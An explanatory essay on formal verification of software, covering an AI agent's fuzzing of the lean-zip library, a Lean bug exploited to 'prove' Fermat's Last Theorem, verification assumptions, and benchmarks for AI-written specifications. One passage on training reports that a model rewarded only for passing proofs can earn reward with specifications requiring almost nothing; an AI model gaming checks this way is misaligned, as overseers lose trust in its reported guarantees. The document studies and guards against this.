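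*To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* describes a test of whether the verified code would survive an attack. The test used fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of strange inputs, runs the software on each, and watches for crashes and misuse of memory. The AI agent running the attack received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Its copy also left out an alternative version of the library that called the original zlib, which is written in C and not covered by the proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

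One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. A ZIP file records the size of the data inside it, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file with a recorded data size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file.

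The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but it calculated that sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the machine gets 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. A malicious ZIP file could trigger this too, by stating the largest possible size. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when the author published.

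Computer Things describes the same mistake in older, informal proofs of binary search, a fast way to search a sorted list. Those proofs treated whole numbers as unlimited, but in many programming languages a large enough sum overflows. The fault could lie in the specification, for describing the wrong kind of number, or in W, for assuming that overflow never happens, and Computer Things points out that the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

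The main theorem doesn't explain the impressive absence of memory errors, because it doesn't cover memory. The absence is due in large part to the Lean language. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. To read the first byte of a block of data, the programmer can give Lean a proof that the block is not empty. Languages like C rely on the programmer to make sure of this, and many others check it while the program runs. Lean's runtime still has to reserve the right amount of memory, and the attack succeeded at that step.

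The main theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. An attacker can bypass lean-zip's compressor and write any bytes into a file for someone else to decompress. The project's documentation, *lean-zip* by kim-em, lists two further weaknesses of this kind. The version that decompresses data piece by piece has no limit on its total output, so a small file can expand until it fills the available space. While the program is extracting an archive, another user of the same machine could also replace a new folder with a link to somewhere else, and the files would end up there.

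### What lean-zip's other theorems add

Code that only copied its input would satisfy the main theorem, so any proof that lean-zip implements zlib has to come from the project's other theorems. The project also proved round trips for gzip and for raw DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib and gzip both use, but copying would satisfy those theorems too.

*Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a guide for AI agents, describes the supporting proofs. Its theorem names match lean-zip's. One theorem shows that the compressor's output consists of some content followed by fewer than eight bits of padding. A compressor that only copied its input would satisfy this theorem too, with no padding. Other theorems describe the bits that the compressor produces and show that a step-by-step model of a DEFLATE decoder recovers the data from them. In this model, the first bit of a block indicates whether it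 is the last block, and the next two bits give its type. A compressor that copied its input would not satisfy these theorems, because most files are not valid DEFLATE data that decodes to itself. Together, the theorems connect the compressor to the format, provided that the model describes the format correctly. Someone has to check the model against the published standard, which is written in English. The library also passed zlib's existing tests, which is separate evidence that it handles the real format.

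None of these theorems requires the compressed data to be shorter than the original, and lean-zip has a setting, level 0, that stores data without compressing it. Adding "the output is always shorter than the input" would make the specification impossible to meet. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file. If a compressor shortened every n-bit file, two of them would have the same compressed version, and no decompressor could recover both. A useful guarantee would have to specify how much shorter the output should be, and for which files. That depends on what people usually compress, so they generally measure compression on sample files.

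Theorems can say much more about how a program works than a round trip does. ImperialViolet's Zstandard decoder uses a table of states to turn bits back into symbols. ImperialViolet had AI models prove four facts about every table that the program builds:

1. The table has the right size.
2. Each symbol has the number of states that its frequency calls for.
3. Every step from one state leads to another valid state.
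4. For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

These facts hold for every table, while the published standard for Zstandard provides three sample tables for testing. The proofs took about 20 minutes, though the models had to rewrite some of the program to make it easier to reason about. The decoder was ten times slower than the usual Zstandard program, and none of the four facts rules that out.

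### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The trusted base consists of the tools and machines that a proof assumes work correctly: the proof checker, compiler, runtime and hardware. A bug in the runtime can make a verified program misbehave. A bug that affects proof checking is potentially worse, because the checker could accept a proof of something false.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how the security company used a bug in Lean in 2026 to produce a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Its mathematical definition returns an empty text if the starting position is extremely far past the end, but the compiled version, which runs on the machine, returned the whole original text. Normally a proof uses only the mathematical definition, but a Lean command called `native_decide`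 lets it settle a question by running the compiled code and trusting the answer. Using both methods, Trail of Bits proved that the same piece of text was empty and that it was not.

Any statement follows from such a contradiction. Let A be "the text is empty" and B be any statement. Since A is true, "A or B" is true. But A is also false, so B must be true. Trail of Bits used Fermat's Last Theorem as B.

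The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it. Five days after the report, they made the compiled function agree with its definition.

Trail of Bits stresses that Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step of a proof, was not at fault. `native_decide` adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean records this as an extra axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Anyone who had Lean list the false proof's axioms would have seen it. Readers of a proof therefore have to look at its axioms as well as its conclusion. The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's developers host independent versions written in other programming languages because a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone. A second kernel helps less with a bad axiom,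 since it checks what follows from the axiom and not whether the axiom is true.

People can sometimes choose which tools to trust. Amazon uses a program, verified in Lean, that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. According to the Lean project, the deployed version does not pass through Lean's compiler. The program's developers wrote their own translator instead, so they have to trust the translator but not the compiler.

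### Assumptions in other verified systems

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) states the assumptions behind its verification of the seL4 operating system kernel. The proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the kernel were all correct. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled kernel behaves like the C code. The proof still assumes that devices such as network cards, which can write directly to a computer's memory, do not write over the kernel. Its basic guarantee also does not cover timing attacks, in which one program learns another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

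An attack on Wi-Fi exploited behavior that an earlier security proof did not cover. When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this exchange, known as a handshake, keeps the key secret and confirms both parties' identities. Vanhoef and Piessens still broke the protection in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). The device starts using the key when it receives the third message. If its reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter. An attacker can cause this by blocking the reply.

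Wi-Fi encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter. After the counter resets, two packets, p₁ and p₂, can get the same stream, k. The attacker sees p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying ⊕ to the two encrypted packets cancels k and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂, so an attacker who can guess one packet can work out the other. Throughout the attack, the key stays secret and both parties are who they claim to be. The 2005 theorem remains true, but it was too weak to protect the data because the model behind it did not cover when a device should install the key.

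Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when some of them fail. They reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network would not deliver the same packet twice. When it did, the system's data could become inconsistent.

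Proofs about cryptography usually also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, which nobody has proved.

### Where the faults were

None of the 16 bugs Fonseca and colleagues found was a mistake in the protocols the three teams had proved correct. Protocols for keeping computers in agreement are hard to get right, so the absence of such mistakes is good evidence that the proofs worked.

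Compilers offer an even better comparison, because researchers have run the same tests on verified and unverified ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), generated random C programs and looked for compilers that translated them wrongly or crashed. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They found a few bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, the verified C compiler, but none in the verified part that optimises programs. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part. They spent about six years of processor time on the search.

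The seL4 team counted 16 defects found in the kernel through testing and months of use before verification, and another 144 found through verification.

To some extent this pattern is inevitable. A proof rules out every departure from the specification in the code it covers, so any remaining bugs must come from somewhere else. How much harm they can do depends on their source. The bugs in lean-zip were a crash and a memory error, which its developers could fix. The 737 MAX's problems involved a sensor and an expectation about pilots, and they led to two plane crashes.

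Testers can also use a written list of assumptions to decide where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

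## Specifications written by AI

AI systems now write proofs as well as programs, and not only in lean-zip. In *VeruSAGE*, a study of AI agents that write proofs about system software, the best agent completed over 80% of the benchmark's tasks. It also completed over 90% of a further set of proofs that human experts had not yet finished. A proof checker can check these proofs, but it cannot tell whether the specification describes what people want. Human judgement now matters most for that question, but AI systems increasingly write the specification too.

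### From a request to a specification

An AI agent can write a specification much as a programmer writes code, by drafting, testing and revising. In Agarwal and colleagues' set-up, the agent receives a problem in English and a file with blanks for the precondition and postcondition. It also gets the documentation for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, along with a worked example and three sample test cases. The agent fills in the blanks, runs a command that tests the draft on the samples, reads any error messages and revises. It has 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 for each problem.

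This agent works alone, so it has to guess whenever the English is ambiguous. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that asks the user instead. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and shows the user a possible test. Suppose someone wants the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, it discards the candidates that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder increased how often they correctly judged AI-written code from 40% to 84%.

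If a program already exists, the AI system can read both the program and the English request. The program contains details that the verifier needs, but it may also contain mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 1,403 programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong, without saying which were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail for a wrong program. Some wrong programs passed anyway, because the AI's specification was too weak to expose the mistake or described the mistaken behaviour as if it were intended. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem.

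### Measuring faithfulness

The most direct way to grade an AI system's specification is to compare it with one written by an expert. Experts work slowly, and *VeriEquivBench* attributes the small size of existing benchmarks, a few hundred simple problems, to this method. Experts also make mistakes. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a reference specification from CLEVER for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. It should require an area of 0 if a is 0, and otherwise require that twice the area, divided by a, equal h. Because a pair of brackets is missing, both requirements apply only if a is 0, so the reference accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. An AI model had correctly required a × h / 2, but its specification could not match this reference.

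*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of check to the same 13,716 AI-written files, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. Only 42.3% of the files that the verifier accepted also passed a vacuity check, a set of test cases and a comparison with a reference. One specification, for a program that should return the shortest list in a collection, omitted the requirement that the result come from the collection.

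The test cases rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. The team proved 63.2% of the remaining files equivalent to the reference. The true share of faithful specifications may be higher, because failing to find a proof of equivalence doesn't show that two specifications differ. The team also picked out 61 references for review and judged 36 to be probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had disagreed with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

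Counting successful proofs can rank AI systems wrongly, because looser specifications are easier to prove. A system that writes them can score higher while guaranteeing less.

### Verus-SpecBench

Agarwal and colleagues evaluate AI-written specifications without reference specifications, by checking each one against test cases with known answers. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. A Verus specification is a logical statement that a computer can't normally run, so the team extended a Verus tool that turns specifications into ordinary Rust functions returning true or false. For each test case, the evaluator first uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If neither can be proved, the evaluator runs the function.

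The test cases form four groups: valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. The earlier example of finding a number's first occurrence in a sorted list shows why all four are useful:

| Test case | Right verdict | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Find 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept the input | The precondition requires each number to be larger than the last |
| Find 2 in 3, 2, 3 | Reject the input | The precondition checks the list's length but not its order |
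| Find 24 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30; the program returns −1 | Accept the output | The postcondition doesn't allow for a missing number |
| Find 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30; the program returns 3 | Reject the output | The postcondition allows any position that holds a 20 |

A specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every case. Nair and colleagues show that a useless specification can pass when an evaluation tests only outputs. They deliberately wrote one that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition ruled out every input the program was supposed to handle. It scored perfectly on the output tests but guaranteed nothing about the program's behavior on those inputs.

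Many of the hardest cases come from people trying to break each other's programs. On Codeforces, once a competitor's program has passed the official tests, rivals can submit an input designed to make it fail, called a hack. If the site rules the input invalid, Agarwal and colleagues add it to their invalid inputs. Otherwise they add it to the valid inputs, and add the attacked program's output to the right or wrong outputs according to the site's checker. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed 77% of the tasks when the evaluation included only cases that a specification should accept. This fell to 58% when the evaluation also included cases that a specification should reject, most of which came from hacks.

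Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 77.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.1%, and three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. These results date from May 2026, and researchers were testing newer models by the autumn, so the kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative than their ranking. For at least 86% of the tasks, some model wrote a specification that passed every test, which suggests that most of the tasks were feasible.

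GPT-5.3-Codex often found it easier to write a program than to specify it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that the model had specified incorrectly, all with exactly one right output for each input. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them.

There were three main kinds of mistakes. Some specifications left out one of the problem's guarantees about its inputs. Others rejected correct outputs. For one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated condition about combining intervals that excluded valid answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 found a simpler condition that worked. The most dangerous mistake was accepting wrong outputs. One specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem required pairs without one.

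Using an AI judge takes less work than building a collection of test cases, because the judge only needs to read the problem and the specification. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 (26%) that tests had shown to be wrong, so a judge like this could remove many bad specifications but would miss some that tests catch.

### Translating back into English

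Such misses may happen because a judge who has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the job between two AI models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the original request, and the other compares the translation with the request.

In one of the paper's examples, the request is to remove the front element of an array. The specification requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which looks reasonable but keeps the front element and drops the last one. The first model describes the result as containing "all elements except the last one", and the second detects that the wrong element has been removed.

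Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a request and a formal text. The formal texts were Dafny specifications of textbook programs and statements of competition problems in the proof systems Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The benchmark's creators made mismatches by altering one side of a correct pair. They also rewrote about a third of the formal texts without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by spotting edits.

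All 182 defective Dafny examples still pass verification, so verification can't help to find these defects. This doesn't show how often defective specifications pass in practice, because the benchmark included only examples that pass.

Amster and colleagues score a judge by averaging the percentage of faithful specifications it approves and the percentage of defective ones it catches. Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown both texts at once, scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language. With back-translation, its score rose by 8.2 to 9.8 points. Some of that improvement came from extra advice in the prompt, such as a list of rewrites that don't change the meaning. When the judge shown both texts at once received the same advice, back-translation still scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher.

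Most of the remaining gain came from approving faithful specifications that the direct judge had wrongly disputed. For Lean, back-translation caught fewer defects than the direct judge with advice, 88.4% compared with 95.9%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid approving a bad specification might therefore prefer the direct judge for Lean. When Amster and colleagues showed the translator the request instead of hiding it, the share of defects caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

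Back-translation's advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when it read both texts, and its score with back-translation was within a point of its score with the extra advice. The weakest judge gained up to 27 points. This is probably because back-translation prevents misreadings that a stronger model rarely makes. However, the comparison between judges used a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the formal text, which had been the weaker version with Sonnet. Amster and colleagues did not test whether the fully separated version would still help Gemini.

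AI judges may still miss a quarter of bad specifications, despite Gemini's high scores. Most of the defective examples in Isabelle and Rocq stated the exact opposite of the request, which is easier to notice than one forgotten condition in an otherwise correct specification.

### Agreement between specifications

If nobody has test cases or a reference, an AI system can write several specifications and check whether they agree. The simplest check is a vote, but this fails when the system tends to repeat the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Out of 30 specifications by one AI model, only five were correct, while eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every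 list, so the mistaken version won the vote.

Dai and colleagues invent two small formal languages for each problem to make repeated mistakes less likely. Both can express the right specification, but they break it into differently shaped pieces, so the AI system can't reuse the structure of its first answer in the second. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On one benchmark, the accepted specifications that allowed the right outputs rejected 96.2% of buggy programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. Agreement is still only indirect evidence that a specification is right, because the AI system can misunderstand the English in the same way in both languages.

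*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) proposes keeping more than one formal candidate for an English statement. The method selects two groups from a pool of AI-written conditions: the least demanding ones that guarantee the statement, and the most demanding ones that the statement guarantees. If the AI system has judged the candidates correctly, a program that meets any condition in the first group satisfies the statement, and a program that violates any condition in the second group does not. The candidates don't settle whether other programs satisfy it.

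### Training AI to write stronger specifications

Researchers can also use faithfulness checks to train AI models. A model rewarded only for successful proofs can earn that reward by writing specifications that require almost nothing of the program. Huang and colleagues therefore give half of the possible reward for specifications that reject wrong outputs and the other half for a usable file that compiles and verifies. The model gets no reward if it changes the program or writes a trivially true specification.

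Giving a specification partial credit for each wrong output it rejects has an advantage over comparing it with a reference. One program searches for an item by name and reports whether it found it. The reference specification required only that the item be there if the program reported finding it, so a program could pass by always reporting failure. This specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained to write specifications at least as strong as the reference added a condition about the first item in the list, which earned the full reward although the new specification rejected only five of the eight. The model trained by Huang and colleagues could still earn more reward by rejecting the rest. It learned to require that the program report success if and only if the item is there, and this specification rejected all eight.

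Performance remained low after training. On a set of longer programs, Huang and colleagues' largest model rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, up from 18.2% before training. The share of its attempts that passed verification nearly doubled, but only to 10.4%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1 rejected 19.6% of wrong outputs and passed verification in 11.1% of attempts. Both rewards were necessary. When the researchers removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, the model rejected more wrong outputs than before training but passed verification less often.

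### Repairs to real software

Most of these experiments use small, self-contained problems. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 500 reports of real problems in public Python projects. The reports come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent must write a patch (a change to the code) that passes hidden tests. In one report, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib complains that certain histograms are cut off. The formal specification requires the plot's boundary to contain every point and to touch an outermost point on each side.

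Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 reports. An AI auditor then looked for inputs on which the model's patches behaved differently from the human developers' patches, and 58.2% of the reports still had a passing patch after this audit. The difference is 26.8% of all reports, or nearly a third of the patches that had passed, though Ma and colleagues mistakenly describe it as 26.8% of passing patches. Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable, since the audit treats the human patch as the right answer and a report can have more than one good solution. Passing the tests was still weak evidence that a patch was correct.

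Giving the agent a correct formal specification raised its score on the hidden tests to about 95%, averaged over three verification tools. Learning which functions to change accounted for some of the gain, but less than half. When the agent also had to prove its program correct and satisfy AI judges that the patch matched the program, the score fell by only 0.9 points. With a structured specification in English, the agent passed the tests on 97.8% of the reports, but only 80.0% passed the audit. This suggests that formal specifications close most of the gap between passing tests and being right. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the formal results were checked by proof and the English ones by a search for differences from the human patch.

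Writing its own specifications did not help the agent, which passed the tests on 83.8% to 85.6% of the reports, about the same as without any specification. Nearly all of those patches came with a successful proof, but the proofs meant little because about half of the specifications behind them failed an audit. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% passed. Those that failed usually described some of the functions involved in a repair correctly but left out others. A typical repair in this benchmark changes two functions and 14 lines of code. A requirement that software harm nobody would have to cover far more, and anything it left out would be unconstrained.

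The AI agent that wrote the correct specifications had access to the problem report, the faulty code, the human patch and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues then checked that the repaired program met each specification, that the faulty one did not, and that AI auditors could not find a serious flaw. The researchers inspected some of the results by hand but could not inspect them all. The intent behind the specifications therefore came from the people who reported the problems, wrote the tests and repaired the code. An agent working on an unsolved problem would have no existing solution to work from.

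### Translation and choice

In all these experiments, people had decided what counted as a correct answer before the AI system began. Codeforces has a program that can check any output, Amster and colleagues use textbook programs and mathematics problems, and developers had already written the patches in SWE-Proof. The results therefore measure how well AI systems translate an agreed intent into a formal language, not how well anyone, human or AI, decides what a program should do.

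Suppose a hospital asks for software that puts the patients with the greatest need first. An AI system could write a flawless specification that ranks patients by their risk of dying, their level of pain, or how much they would benefit from treatment. Back-translation would reveal which ranking it had chosen, but the hospital's request doesn't determine which is right. Test cases would not settle the question either, because to label an output right or wrong, someone has to decide whether a patient in severe pain should wait behind one who is comfortable but in more danger.

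AI systems can at least help people notice that they have a choice to make. Dai and colleagues found that disagreement between their two languages could reveal an ambiguity in the request, and TiCoder turns such ambiguities into questions. But TiCoder asks only one user. The patient in pain and the patient in danger might give opposite answers, and the system would then need a rule for choosing between those answers.

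## Which harms can be stated and checked

People may agree on a harm that they want software to avoid and still be unable to prove that it does. Their specification language may have no way to express the harm. If it can, there may still be no general procedure for deciding which programs cause it. Even where a proof is possible, finding it may take too much time or computation, and this is the only one of the three problems that faster tools help with.

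### Bad events and good events

Pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to specify a program that sorts a list, but a heart monitor runs for months, and what it does during that time matters. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) therefore treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, each a snapshot of the program at one moment. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set.

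A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a pump delivering more than 10 milligrams of a drug in an hour. If a run breaks this rule, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. The term is broader than its everyday meaning, since Alpern and Schneider's examples include serving requests in the order they arrive. Hoare's theorem about division is also a safety property, in which the bad event is stopping with a wrong answer.

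A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a nurse answers every alarm. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the answer might still come. Liveness is therefore a weak protection, since an answer after ten years would satisfy it. Adding a 60-second deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a later answer cannot undo a missed deadline.

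The two kinds also need different proofs. Proving safety usually means finding a statement that is true at the start, that every step keeps true, and that rules out the bad event. Proving liveness usually means finding a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the remainder in Hoare's division program when y is positive.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P combines a safety property with a liveness property:

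1. Let S contain every run that never becomes hopeless, meaning that each beginning of the run could still continue into a run in P. S is a safety property.
2. Let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. L is a liveness property, because any beginning either can continue into P or is already hopeless, and in both cases it has a continuation in L.
3. A run that is in both S and L must be in P, and every run in P is in both.

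The theorem covers everything that people can judge by looking at one run at a time. Some harms are not like that.

### Harms that no single run reveals

Suppose a clinic's website replies "wrong password" when someone enters a patient's email address with a made-up password, but "no such account" when the address doesn't belong to a patient. Anyone who knows Ann's email address can then find out whether she is a patient. To detect this leak, we have to compare two runs that differ in the secret, in this case whether Ann is a patient, because each run looks harmless on its own.

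Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. A property is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all its possible runs. Languages such as linear temporal logic (LTL), which describe one run at a time, cannot express secrecy in general. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes an extension, HyperLTL, that can refer to several runs at once. One form of secrecy looks like this:

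*∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)*

Here π and π′ are any two runs, l is the public input, o is the output an outsider can observe, and G means "at every moment". If the public inputs agree, the observable outputs must always agree, whatever the secrets are. The clinic's website fails this condition because it gives two different replies to the same public input.

Average waiting time also depends on more than one run. One patient can wait three hours while the average is 20 minutes, if enough other patients wait less than 20 minutes. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish a limit on the average within each run, which is an ordinary property, from a limit on the average over all runs, which is a hyperproperty. Two runs are enough to show the clinic's leak, but no fixed number of slow runs proves that the overall average is too high, because there may be many more fast ones.

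Equal treatment can take either form. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes a network as fair when it ignores sensitive features in deciding who gets credit or a job. We can check this by comparing the network's decisions on two applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex. A lender could pass this test and still refuse women more often, because it relies on occupation and men and women tend to have different ones. Checking a limit on the difference in refusal rates requires considering all the runs together and knowing how many applicants of each kind there are, which is not in the program.

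Hyperproperties also undermine the argument that a program is acceptable if it does only what a complete specification allows. Clarkson and Schneider give a counterexample for secrecy. A system unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so an observer who sees the output learns nothing for certain. If a programmer replaces this system with one that always outputs the secret bit, the new system does nothing the old one could not have done, but it reveals the secret every time. The HyperLTL formula above does not have this weakness, because removing runs cannot create a pair of runs that disagree. It would also have rejected the original system.

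HyperLTL can't express some requirements either. Finkbeiner's example is promptness, which requires every run to respond by the same deadline, whatever that deadline is. A richer logic that can compare moments across all runs expresses promptness in one line. A hospital that already knows which deadline it wants doesn't need the richer logic, because it can write the number into the specification.

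### Bounds on probability

Every sensor fails sometimes, so for many systems the claim "the bad state is never reached" is false. A specification can instead require that the probability of reaching a bad state be at most p. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) accept such a bound as one form of safety guarantee. They think society should ideally decide the acceptable risk through collective deliberation.

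Suppose a drug pump develops a fault. In each hour that the fault lasts, there is a 90% chance that staff repair it, a 1% chance that it injures the patient, and a 9% chance that nothing changes. Let x be the chance that the fault eventually injures the patient. Either the injury happens in the first hour, or nothing changes and the patient faces the same risk again:

*x = 0.01 + 0.09x*

So x = 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. The pump meets a bound of 2% but not 1%. Verification tools solve systems of such equations for models with many more states.

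The answer is exact for the model, but the hourly figures come from maintenance records, and if those figures are wrong, the bound is wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example with two sensors that each fail on at most one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on at most one flight in 1,000,000. That bound no longer follows if ice can block both sensors at once, because the failures are then not independent.

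### Five harms

The harms that people want to prevent differ in how many runs a specification must compare and how much of the world it must describe:

| Harm | What has to be judged | What has to be modelled besides the program |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | One run | The computer's memory |
| Leaked record | Two runs that differ in the secret | What an outsider can observe |
| Biased refusal rate | All runs, weighted by how often they occur | Who applies |
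| Misleading answer | A conversation and its effect on the reader | What the reader knows and concludes |
| Slow decline in a town's employment | Years of events, with and without the software | The town's economy |

In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. This is a bad event at an identifiable moment, so its absence is a safety property.

Checking that software doesn't leak a record normally requires comparing runs, but people can often check a stricter safety property instead. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. This rule is easier to check because it concerns one run at a time, but it forbids many harmless messages, so it suits only software that can do its job without sending them.

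A specification that covers a biased refusal rate has to describe the applicants as well as the program. It still needs only facts that a lender can count, such as how many people in each group apply and what their applications contain.

A specification that describes only inputs and outputs is not enough to identify a misleading answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and it correctly replies that an adult can take eight 500-milligram tablets. A pharmacist knows that this limit includes any paracetamol in cold remedies, but a patient who is also taking a cold remedy may conclude that eight tablets are still safe. The text is the same in both conversations, so a specification that describes only the text must accept both or reject both, and rejecting both would ban a correct answer. To tell them apart, the specification must include what the reader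 knows and concludes. The designers can make the chatbot add a warning, but whether it works still depends on the reader.

A model of people is an assumption about the world, like Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within seconds. Psychologists would have to test the model.

Employment needs a larger model and has no obvious bad event. A council could choose one, such as fewer than 10,000 jobs in the town, and "employment never falls below 10,000" would then be a safety property of the model. But the town might have lost those jobs without the software, so a specification of harm caused by the software needs a baseline for comparison. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further, arguing from information theory that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like harm is incomplete. A council can remove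 some of the ambiguity by choosing a threshold and a baseline, but its specification then covers only the harm it has chosen to measure.

### Rice's theorem

Once a harm is stated precisely, someone still has to check whether a program can cause it. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about behavioural properties, which are properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for all programs which ones have it.

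An example shows why. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs a certain patient's name. Take any program Q and any input x, and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run Q on x and discard whatever it outputs.
2. Output the patient's name.

The new program outputs the name if Q finishes on x, and otherwise never reaches the second step. The checker would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes on any given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. The same construction works for other behavioural properties with small changes.

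Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour and not to its text, so a tool can easily decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs, so the two-case proof for Max is still valid. A verifier avoids this limit by sometimes failing to answer, as Dafny does when it rejects a correct program because its solver has found no proof. Programmers can then rewrite the program to make it easier to prove, or use a language that excludes the difficult cases, as the safe part of Rust does for memory errors. Researchers have still built automatic tools for existing C code, and the software verification competition SV-COMP (2026) has a category for memory safety in C programs.

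Checking whether a specification contradicts itself can also be undecidable. Finkbeiner reports that no procedure can determine, for every HyperLTL formula, whether any set of runs could satisfy it. The difficulty arises with formulas of the form "for every run there is another run such that...", which include several standard definitions of secrecy. The question is decidable for formulas that only have the form "for every pair of runs...", like the one above.

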